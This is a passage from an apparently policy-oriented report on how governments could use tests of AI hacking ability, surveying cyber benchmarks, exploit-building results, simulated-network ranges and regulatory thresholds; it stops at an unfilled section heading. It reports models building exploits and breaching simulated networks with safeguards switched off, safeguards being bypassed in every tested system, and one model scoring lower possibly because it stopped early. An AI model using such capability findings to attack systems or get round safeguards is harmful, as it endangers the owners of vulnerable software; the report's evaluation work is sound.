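# Measuring AI hacking ability for government: the tests that exist and what policy would need to use them

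## What tests of AI hacking ability are, and what a government would use them for

Tests of AI hacking ability measure how well an AI model can carry out the tasks that make up a cyberattack. Testers give the model a security problem, usually inside a closed computer environment, and score what it achieves. AI companies run such tests before they release a model, and specialist firms, academics and government bodies run their own. The same skills are useful for defence and attack, since a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or help an intruder get in.

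Governments have a practical reason to want test results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in how a system is set up that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to get something the system should refuse. An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps on its own. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models.

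An attack on an organisation usually has several stages. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists seven: the attacker gathers information about the target, gets in, secures a stable presence, obtains credentials such as passwords, gains higher privileges, moves on to other machines and finally achieves the objective, typically control of the whole network. Ability at one stage does not reliably predict ability at the next.

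Three government bodies matter most here. The AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, tests advanced AI models for the British government. The UK government (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, is the US government's AI testing body. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence service and also protects the government's classified networks.

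### Three families of test

The simplest tests are sets of questions on subjects such as network protocols, cryptography and the behaviour of malicious software, and a computer can mark the answers. They are useful early in a model's development, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that on their own they may not reflect what a skilled attacker can do. The testing firm Irregular makes the same distinction in its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which concentrates on practical capability (the ability to apply know-how to reach a goal) rather than knowledge.

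Single-skill tasks test hacking ability directly. The most common kind is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden piece of text. Other tasks give the model a program and score whether it finds the flaw, or give it a known flaw and score whether it produces a working exploit. Irregular cautions that the same capability can look quite different in different settings. For example, gathering information about a company from outside its network differs from doing so from inside, so a good score on any of these tasks does not automatically carry over to another setting.

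The most ambitious tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack. The model has to choose its own route and recover from its mistakes.

Testing at the AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved through these forms. It began in 2023 with questions put to chatbots, then turned to capture-the-flag tasks. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of its apprentice-level tasks, which call for under a year of human experience. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models were completing half of them. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. It also became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network,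 in three of ten attempts. For its next range, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI built a network with defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

The testers got that result after switching off the model's cyber safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and account checks that limit what users can get from it. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The 12 successes are evidence of what the model can do, but they don't establish what a member of the public could get it to do. Separate studies address that question, either by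 trying to defeat the safeguards or by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

### What a government would do with a result

An official might use a score to follow a trend, warn defenders, decide who gets access to a model before its release, impose a legal duty, or judge a model that comes from abroad or that anyone can download. The same score may be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

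Following a trend is the use that demands the least of a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate (50% in AISI's case). In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

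Suppose AISI's methods bring out too little of each model's ability, so that every time horizon it measures is half the true one. The measured doubling time would still be correct, because the same proportional error is in every figure and cancels when one is divided by another. But the measured date at which models reach a fixed level would be late, and so would any decision that depends on it. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, models would pass that level 4.7 months before the measurements showed it. If the measured horizons were a quarter of the true ones, the delay would be 9.4 months.

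The bias may also change over time. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, the AI Security Institute found that the best outside agent software raised success rates by almost 40% over a basic set-up in late 2024, and that the gap later showed signs of closing. A chart based only on the basic set-up would therefore have shown faster progress than the best agents were making. Saturation has the opposite effect, because once leading models score near the maximum, their scores can barely rise even if their ability does. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), that his company had judged public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025.

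A warning to defenders can rest on a rough figure, but it must be right about who is in danger. Alongside AISI's December result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the test somewhat overstated the danger, the warning would do little harm, because the usual advice (install security updates, control access, keep logs) is sound anyway. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses, and it attributed their falling cost largely to ready-made hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", in the words Martin quotes. For a small firm with unpatched machines, a test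 of a cheap model on a badly kept network may be more informative than the best model's score on a hardened one.

Deciding who gets a model before release leaves much less room for error, because the official has to know which side of a threshold the model falls on. When AISI's staff improved the agent software around one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A threshold between the two scores would have led to opposite decisions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks can overstate ability when a model has trained on the test data, and that outside parties have reportedly drawn more cyber ability from some models than pre-release testing had found. Officials who rely on such scores may therefore keep a useful tool from people who repair software, or allow a dangerous model onto the market.

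The official also has to decide how much to rely on the safeguards. By December 2025 AISI had found a way around them in every system it had tested, though the effort ranged from minutes to many hours of expert work. A result with safeguards off is therefore a reasonable guide to what a determined and skilled user might achieve, but a much less reliable guide to what an ordinary user might.

If the law requires testing, the results must also withstand a challenge. In October 2026 Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the Trump administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A company subject to such a mandate will want to know whether a second laboratory running the same test would get the same result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*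 recommends that a test's design, scoring and difficulty be clear and ideally open to inspection. Such openness is hard to reconcile with security, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Tasks that anyone can read may also end up in the next model's training data.

The law would also have to specify whether it regulates the model, the system built around it, or both. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested whether a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, could find nine weaknesses they had planted in a target. Inside a purpose-built system, the model found all nine. Without the system's handcrafted parts, it found none when success meant causing a verified crash, and two when success meant citing the right line of code. A rule that credited the full score to the model alone would restrict a model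 that could do almost nothing by itself and leave the surrounding system unregulated.

It is often useful for a government to know how far a foreign or open-weight model lags behind the leading models in hacking ability. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run it and nobody can recall it. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the narrower gap holds, defenders have roughly four to seven months between the release of a closed model with a new ability and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

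An error common to both models largely cancels in such a comparison, as it does in a trend, but an error caused by testing them differently does not. For example, testers who tune their agent software to American models and then run a Chinese model on it unchanged will make the gap look wider than it is. Scores from different publications are even harder to compare because, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) observes, studies differ in their tasks, their agent software and what they count as success. AISI and CAISI avoided that difficulty in July 2026 when they jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on one benchmark of exploit development and gives 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

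### From a test to a consequence

A government that wants to act on test scores needs a measurement regime, which consists of tests, rules for running them, thresholds, and a body with the power or duty to act on the results. Each part depends on the one before it.

| Link | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|
| Test | Which tasks the model attempts, and what counts as success |
| Running conditions | Which agent software, how many attempts, how much text the model may read and write, and whether safeguards are on |
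| Figure | How the attempts become a number, and with what margin of error |
| Threshold | The level of ability at which action is due |
| Decision-maker | Who declares that a model has reached that level |
| Power | What entitles that body to see the model and to compel anyone |
| Consequence | What then happens to the model, its developer or its users |

A benchmark's scoring rule can mark an attempt right or wrong, but someone still has to set the test conditions and decide which number to report. No benchmark contains a reason why a score of 60% should be acceptable and 70% should not. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that benchmarks can still become policy instruments in practice, and proposes treating them as claims about measurement that are as open to dispute as any other.

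AI companies can make different release decisions about models with similar test scores. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two companies still made different release decisions, because each had its own threshold and its own people to apply it.

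Under OpenAI's published definition, a model reaches the top threshold, "Critical", if, for example, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. No benchmark score translates directly into that definition, so someone has to judge whether a model meets it. When OpenAI assessed its Astra model before release, it preliminarily concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. A regime therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for models that testers cannot place either above or below a threshold.

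Public bodies' main weakness is their limited power to demand test results. Outside testers depend on the companies' goodwill, and they get short testing windows and limited access to the models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In the United States, federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to establish a classified benchmarking process, and by August 4 the White House had finalised a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Participation is voluntary, so the government can get results from companies that agree to take part, but the framework gives it no general power to demand them.

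## Choosing tests of single skills

Most published tests of hacking ability cover one skill at a time. They differ mainly in how much the model has to achieve before it scores. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) compares building an exploit to climbing a ladder. The attacker reaches the faulty code, makes the program crash, gains some control over it and finally achieves arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any program on the target. Some benchmarks give full marks for an early step, and others only for the last. A model that fails the easy tests is probably not dangerous on its own, and one that passes the hardest probably is. For models in between, whether an official judges them dangerous depends heavily on which test the official picks.

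### Questions, code and puzzles

Meta's CyberSecEval, which dates from December 2023, first tested whether a chatbot writes insecure code when a programmer asks for help and whether it complies with requests to assist an attack. Neither measures attack skill, because a model can write careless code without being able to break into anything, and it can agree to help an attacker but give useless help. SeCodePLT, a larger benchmark of secure coding, has 1,658 tasks, but *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks that involve no exploitation. Tests like these suit a rule about the quality of AI-written code, but they are no basis for deciding who may use a powerful model.

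Capture-the-flag benchmarks require the model to break something, and scoring is pass or fail. New York University's NYU CTF Bench has 200 tasks and Stanford's Cybench has 40. Both date from 2024, as does 3CB, a smaller set from the research group Apart.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* puts Cybench scores at 10% in early 2024 and 82% in November 2025, with the sharp rise in the second half of 2025. Scores on OpenAI's own set of professional-level puzzles have also risen. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3% in June 2026, under a rule that counts a puzzle as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds.

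At such scores, the puzzles can no longer rank the leading models. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* mentions several uses they still have, including comparing smaller models and confirming that a model has reached a given level. An official could also use them as a cheap first screen, and postpone the expensive tests if a new open-weight model solves very few. A high score is much less informative than a low one because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the puzzles mostly contain invented flaws in small programs.

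The AI Security Institute's (AISI) narrow tasks are also puzzles, but they are private. AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty, so it can still measure progress on the harder tasks after models have mastered the easier ones. Mythos Preview scored 73% at expert level in spring 2026, which left some room to measure further improvement. AISI also used the narrow tasks to estimate how far open-weight models lag, and found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

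Because the tasks are private, outsiders cannot check whether a task rated expert-level needs an expert. A company given a legal duty because of its expert-level score would have grounds to complain.

### Known flaws in real software

The next group of benchmarks uses real flaws that people have already found and repaired, rather than invented ones. *CyberGym* (2025), from a team at UC Berkeley, is the largest, with 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code from before the repair, and it has to write an input that triggers the flaw. A computer grades the answer by running the input and checking for a crash. *CyberGym* also includes versions that give the model more information, and versions that give it less and so come closer to finding a flaw from scratch.

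The best result in the original CyberGym study was about 20%, according to Lee and Brumley. Within a year, models were good enough at this skill to help build the next test. For that test, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write inputs that would trigger certain flaws, because it had done well on CyberGym. They then checked each input by hand.

However, crashing a program falls far short of taking control of a computer. Lee and Brumley note that fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks, can also trigger flaws. A high CyberGym score means that AI can confirm reported flaws in bulk, so software maintainers should expect more reports and need a way to sort them. The score does not show that the model can do anything harmful with the flaws it confirms.

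Two smaller benchmarks go further, mainly on web applications. CVE-Bench, from the University of Illinois, contains 40 critical flaws in web software, and its grader checks for real damage, such as an agent logging in as administrator without the password. The best agents in the original 2025 study exploited 13% of the flaws, but that figure is too old to describe any current model.

BountyBench, from Stanford, contains 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, known as bug bounties, across 25 systems. Its three kinds of task are finding a flaw, exploiting it and repairing it. This is its most useful feature for policy, because an official can compare how much a model helps attackers with how much it helps defenders on the same flaws. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page covers ten AI systems and 24 tasks, but has results for only 28% of the possible pairs of system and task. Two AI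 systems may therefore have attempted quite different tasks, so their average scores are weak evidence of which is better.

Web flaws get less attention than browser flaws, partly because exploiting them usually takes fewer steps. But many small organisations depend on web software, so a government that wants to protect them should not drop tests of web exploitation just because those tests are less impressive.

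### ExploitBench and the value of partial credit

ExploitBench covers the whole ladder, and AISI and CAISI used it in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Seunghyun Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon and the security company Bugcrowd published it in May 2026. It consists of 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Microsoft's Edge and much server software also use V8. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the repair and a description of the flaw, and has to build an exploit against the unrepaired version with its normal defences switched on.

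The benchmark measures how well the model can turn a published patch into an attack, without having to find the vulnerability itself. This ability is a danger to everyone who installs updates late.

Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 milestones. Software inside the test environment checks each one, with no human or AI judge. It repeats the check three times with different hidden values, and the model gets credit only if its exploit works every time. This is the benchmark's main protection against cheating and answers copied from a published write-up. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed values, and none had earned credit.

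The table below gives results for four of the nine models. Each figure is the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached at least one milestone of that kind in three attempts. The "barrier" is V8's sandbox, a defence meant to stop a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker access to the rest of the program.

| What the model achieved | Milestones | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
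|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 40 |
| Triggered the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside the barrier | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Got beyond the barrier | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Achieved arbitrary code execution | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had counted only arbitrary code execution, all eight publicly available models in the study would have scored zero under these conditions. An official would have seen no difference between Haiku 4.5, which rarely triggered a flaw, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained some control on 16. The milestones also show where models get stuck. In May 2026 the best public models were stuck at the barrier, which Mythos Preview had shown a model could get past. This was an early warning that a pass-or-fail score would not have provided.

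Partial credit can overstate a model's ability. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that reaching the faulty code is mostly a matter of reading, because the model receives the repair. If all 16 milestones applied to every flaw and counted equally, a model could score 12.5% without triggering any of the flaws. Officials should therefore ask for the number of flaws at each stage and be wary of an average over milestones.

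In the study, Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per attempt, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000. It fully exploited 18 of the flaws, which works out to roughly $1,400 per full exploit, including the failed attempts. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws. The comparison leaves out human labour costs, but it suggests that installing browser updates late was already becoming more dangerous in May.

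### Reading the published ExploitBench scores

Correct published figures for the same model on the same benchmark can differ because they count different versions of the test. Lee and Brumley report 18 full exploits for Mythos Preview in the plain version and 16 in a version where the software guides the model as it works. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, report 21 for the two versions combined. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran its own models on the benchmark and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify.

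The figures for GPT-5.5 are harder to reconcile. In the paper, it achieved arbitrary code execution on one flaw, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's coding tool. Cheng and colleagues and Bugcrowd both report two, and a later run may explain the difference. But Bugcrowd also describes GPT-5.5 as "bypassing the sandbox for around 50% of vulnerabilities", while the paper shows it getting past the sandbox on two flaws at most. The paper's figure near half, 22 of 41, is for gaining control inside the sandbox, in the coached version. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in the subject because it runs bug-bounty programmes, and it employs one of the benchmark's authors. An official who read only its summary would have thought public models much more dangerous than the tests had shown.

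The benchmark was saturated by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% for that model, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI does not define the percentage. It might be an average over several runs or a share of milestones, but it cannot be a simple count of the 41 flaws exploited, because 32 would be 78.0% and 33 would be 80.5%. If it is a share of milestones, Sol must have fully exploited fewer than 78.5% of the flaws. The definition makes no difference to a perfect score, but a threshold of, say, 75% would mean different things under the two definitions.

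OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the 41 flaws in training, since they are public. It built an internal version of the test from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limits on the run. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

The drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to contamination. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution, and the new set's targets include full Chrome releases. The new set does show a large gap between two models that were much closer on the old one. Its weakness for government use is that OpenAI built it, ran it and reported the results on its own models.

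No version of ExploitBench measures how well a model would attack other kinds of software. Attacking a badly configured cloud account or a weak login page takes different skills. V8 is also an unusually hard target, so a low score does not show that a model is safe. The public models that scored zero on full exploits in May might well have been able to attack an easier target.

Lee and Brumley say the benchmark also does not cover turning an exploit into a usable weapon, for example one that avoids security software, or reliability on machines that differ from the test machine. They warn against treating the scores as a success rate for real attacks.

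### ExploitGym and the choice of what counts

ExploitGym, also released in May 2026, addresses the problem of the single target by drawing its 898 tasks from real flaws in three areas: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Academics at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and two other universities designed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, gave access to models and helped with some runs.

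The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that retrieves a hidden piece of text. A second AI system reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw. In the first round, with a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5%), GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54.

Cheng and colleagues add that Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 tasks, or 25%. The judge credited 157 of these and gave no credit for the other 69, because the model had got in some other way. The figure of 157 is right for a researcher who studies one skill, but 226 is more useful to an official who wants to know how often the model can break into such a system, since it matters little to a victim which flaw the attacker used.

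Both exploit benchmarks test V8, but neither gives a general rate at which Mythos Preview can exploit it, because the results depend on the test conditions. Mythos Preview exploited 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws (21%) with the defences off, and 44% of ExploitBench's with the defences on. One would expect a lower rate with the defences on, but ExploitBench gave the model the repair and counted the best of three attempts, while ExploitGym withheld the repair and set a two-hour limit. The two sets of flaws also differ.

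A low score on ExploitGym may also understate a model's ability if the model stops early or refuses to continue. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. But Opus 4.7's attempts lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the lower score may not mean that the newer model is weaker.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, this time without a time limit. The same comparison lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%, but according to a footnote that score belongs to Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable, so the 30.4% is not a score for Fable as ordinary users get it.

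ExploitGym can still separate the leading models, and it covers far more software than ExploitBench. However, its highest achievable score is unknown, because for many tasks the builders confirmed only that the flaw could be triggered, not that it could be exploited. If only half the tasks are solvable, a model that scores 42% is already close to the maximum score.

Anthropic's SCONE-bench instead scores a model by how much money it could steal, in a simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. On 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. A minister will understand that figure immediately, but it depends heavily on how much money each contract happened to hold, so one additional success can change the ranking. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos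 Preview being the only model to exploit all 12.

### Benchmarks from security firms

All the benchmarks described so far contain flaws that somebody already knew about. Irregular released FrontierCyber in late June 2026 to test models on real systems without planted flaws or set solutions. The target might be a phone, a database or a web service, usually with its normal defences, and the model is given a goal such as reading a protected file. It proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Irregular also records partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model that should see only the browser mentions that name, it has probably accessed restricted information.

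This design brings the test closer to real attacks, but it makes scores harder to compare, because the systems change as their makers repair them and flaws become public. Irregular therefore freezes the contents of the test in dated snapshots. It still advises against comparing a June run with a September run on the same snapshot, because the tasks may have become easier by then.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows beforehand how hard a task is. Irregular predicts difficulty from features such as the strength of the defences, and sorts the tasks into four bands. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

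| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better, but the difficulty bands did not match how hard the models found the tasks. Both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and Hard was Sol's best band. Irregular allows for this by treating its predictions of difficulty as estimates, correcting them after the runs and judging ability over the whole suite. But until the bands fit the results, a rule that took effect when a model "solves Hard tasks" would rely on an unreliable measure of difficulty.

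Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports that the same model achieved arbitrary code execution in hardened browsers during expert-led assessments with production safeguards off. Both findings can be true, since the targets and the amount of expert involvement may have differed. But a government with only the FrontierCyber result would have underestimated the model, so release decisions that depend on a benchmark of this kind should also use expert testing.

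An older Irregular suite of 22 narrow tasks shows how unevenly single skills have advanced. Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It averaged 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for the earlier model, Sol. An overall average would have hidden that evasion was the one skill on which Astra had barely improved.

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* names OpenAI and Anthropic as users of its tests, and Irregular carried out the Astra assessment with OpenAI. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses, and it also benefits if they decide that older tests are no longer useful. Slater, whom Axios quotes on the limits of public benchmarks, has a similar interest, because his company Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing. He says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within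 four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise.

The consultancy Booz Allen launched its Cyber Weapon Index on September 2, 2026, together with a product for defending against autonomous AI attacks (Booz Allen, 2026), so alarming results are good for its business. The index has two parts. The Vulnerability Research Score measures how well a model finds flaws in real software, and the Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far a model gets through a complete intrusion on its own.

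One of the nine American and nine Chinese models in the first edition completed the intrusion. OODA Loop's *Companies Have 6 Months to Prepare for Automated Attacks* identifies it as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that a model that had ranked 15th matched the leader after Booz Allen gave it additional attack software.

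Because of that experiment, governments should not use the index to decide which models to restrict. If a government restricted only the models at the top of the ranking, an attacker could take one from near the bottom and add software. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. This conclusion suits a firm that sells defences, but it agrees with Riegler and colleagues' finding that a purpose-built system can make even a tiny model effective. The index can still help officials explain to the public how far AI attacks have come.

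### Matching a test to a decision

An official should decide before testing begins which results will count. Otherwise, the decision-maker can pick the most convenient score afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) already separates results in this way, listing the cyber evaluations that inform the company's judgment about "Critical" ability apart from "additional informational assessments".

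For a release decision, the best single-skill test is probably a fresh set of recent flaws, graded by milestones and run by a government body, with expert testing alongside. OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench shows that a company can build such a set within months, but no government has published one. The table summarizes the scores that were public by September 2026.

| Test | Skill | Public or private | Can it separate leading models? | Policy use it fits |
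|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval and secure-coding tests | Writing safe code, refusing to assist attacks | Public | Not on attack skill | Standards for AI coding tools |
| NYU CTF Bench, Cybench, 3CB | Solving security puzzles | Public | No | First screen for small or open-weight models |
| AISI's narrow tasks | Puzzles at four levels of difficulty | Private | Partly, at expert level | Following trends, measuring the lag of open-weight models |
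| CyberGym | Triggering known flaws | Public | Doubtful | Preparing software maintainers for more reports |
| CVE-Bench, BountyBench | Exploiting known flaws, mainly in web software; BountyBench also covers finding and repair | Public | Too few recent scores to tell | Advice to small organisations, comparing attack with defence |
| ExploitBench, original 41 flaws | Building exploits for one browser engine | Public | Not at the very top | Comparing models below the top, advice on how fast to install updates |
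| ExploitBench, OpenAI's 20 newer flaws | The same skill on recent flaws | Private | Yes | Evidence for a release decision, if a government can repeat it |
| ExploitGym | Building exploits for many kinds of software | Public | Yes | Comparing models under identical conditions |
| FrontierCyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real systems | Private, with a published design | Yes, within one snapshot | Evidence for a release decision, alongside expert testing |
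| Cyber Weapon Index | Finding flaws, progress through an intrusion | Private test, published scores | Yes, for models without added software | Public warnings |

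## Testing whole attacks on simulated networks

Single-skill tests leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult: planning a route, using the results of one step to take the next, and recovering from mistakes. A cyber range tests all of these together. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the AI Security Institute (AISI) began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that real attackers face.

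A model's ability to recover from mistakes strongly affects how often it completes a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If one failure ends the attack, the model will complete about 19% of its attempts. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it will complete about 92%. The real benefit is smaller, because a model that fails at a step once is more likely to fail at it again. Even so, two models with equal scores on single tasks could perform very differently on a range if one recovers from mistakes better than the other.

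### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The designers of AISI's first two published ranges deliberately built a weak route into each. "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network), and the model must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can see how far a failed attempt got. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a plant. The security firm SpecterOps helped design and build the ranges, according to an acknowledgement from AISI quoted on the firm's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

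The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two estimates of how long a human expert would need to complete The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours, while AISI's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview gives 20. Anyone who converts completion of the range into a time horizon will therefore credit the same model with a 14-hour or a 20-hour task, depending on which estimate they use.

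The first of these studies compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Larger budgets raised the scores further. The best single attempt reached 22 steps, or 69% of the total, but AISI estimated that these steps made up about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work, or 43%. An official who sees only the step count will therefore overestimate how close a model is to finishing.

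The models did much worse on Cooling Tower. The most recent ones averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no attempt got beyond the third.

Mythos Preview came next, completing the attack on The Last Ones in three of its ten attempts in April 2026. According to the AI Security Institute, it averaged 22 of the 32 steps over all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The seven incomplete attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The two models' overall averages are fairly close, even though only Mythos Preview took over the network.

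Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in the same tests. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

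With only ten attempts each, the rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six could be due to chance. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real change. These results also show a problem with requiring one test per named model. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to the participants in its software-security initiative. Some published benchmark scores came from the early version. A developer could satisfy a one-test rule by testing a version that nobody outside the company ever uses, so the rule should require a new test when the model changes substantially.

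AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once it had access to the network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reported that by August 2026, after the release of the open-weight Kimi K3, this ability was no longer confined to a few closed models. Neither range could show what a model would do against a well-defended network, because neither had active defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

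### Zero Energy

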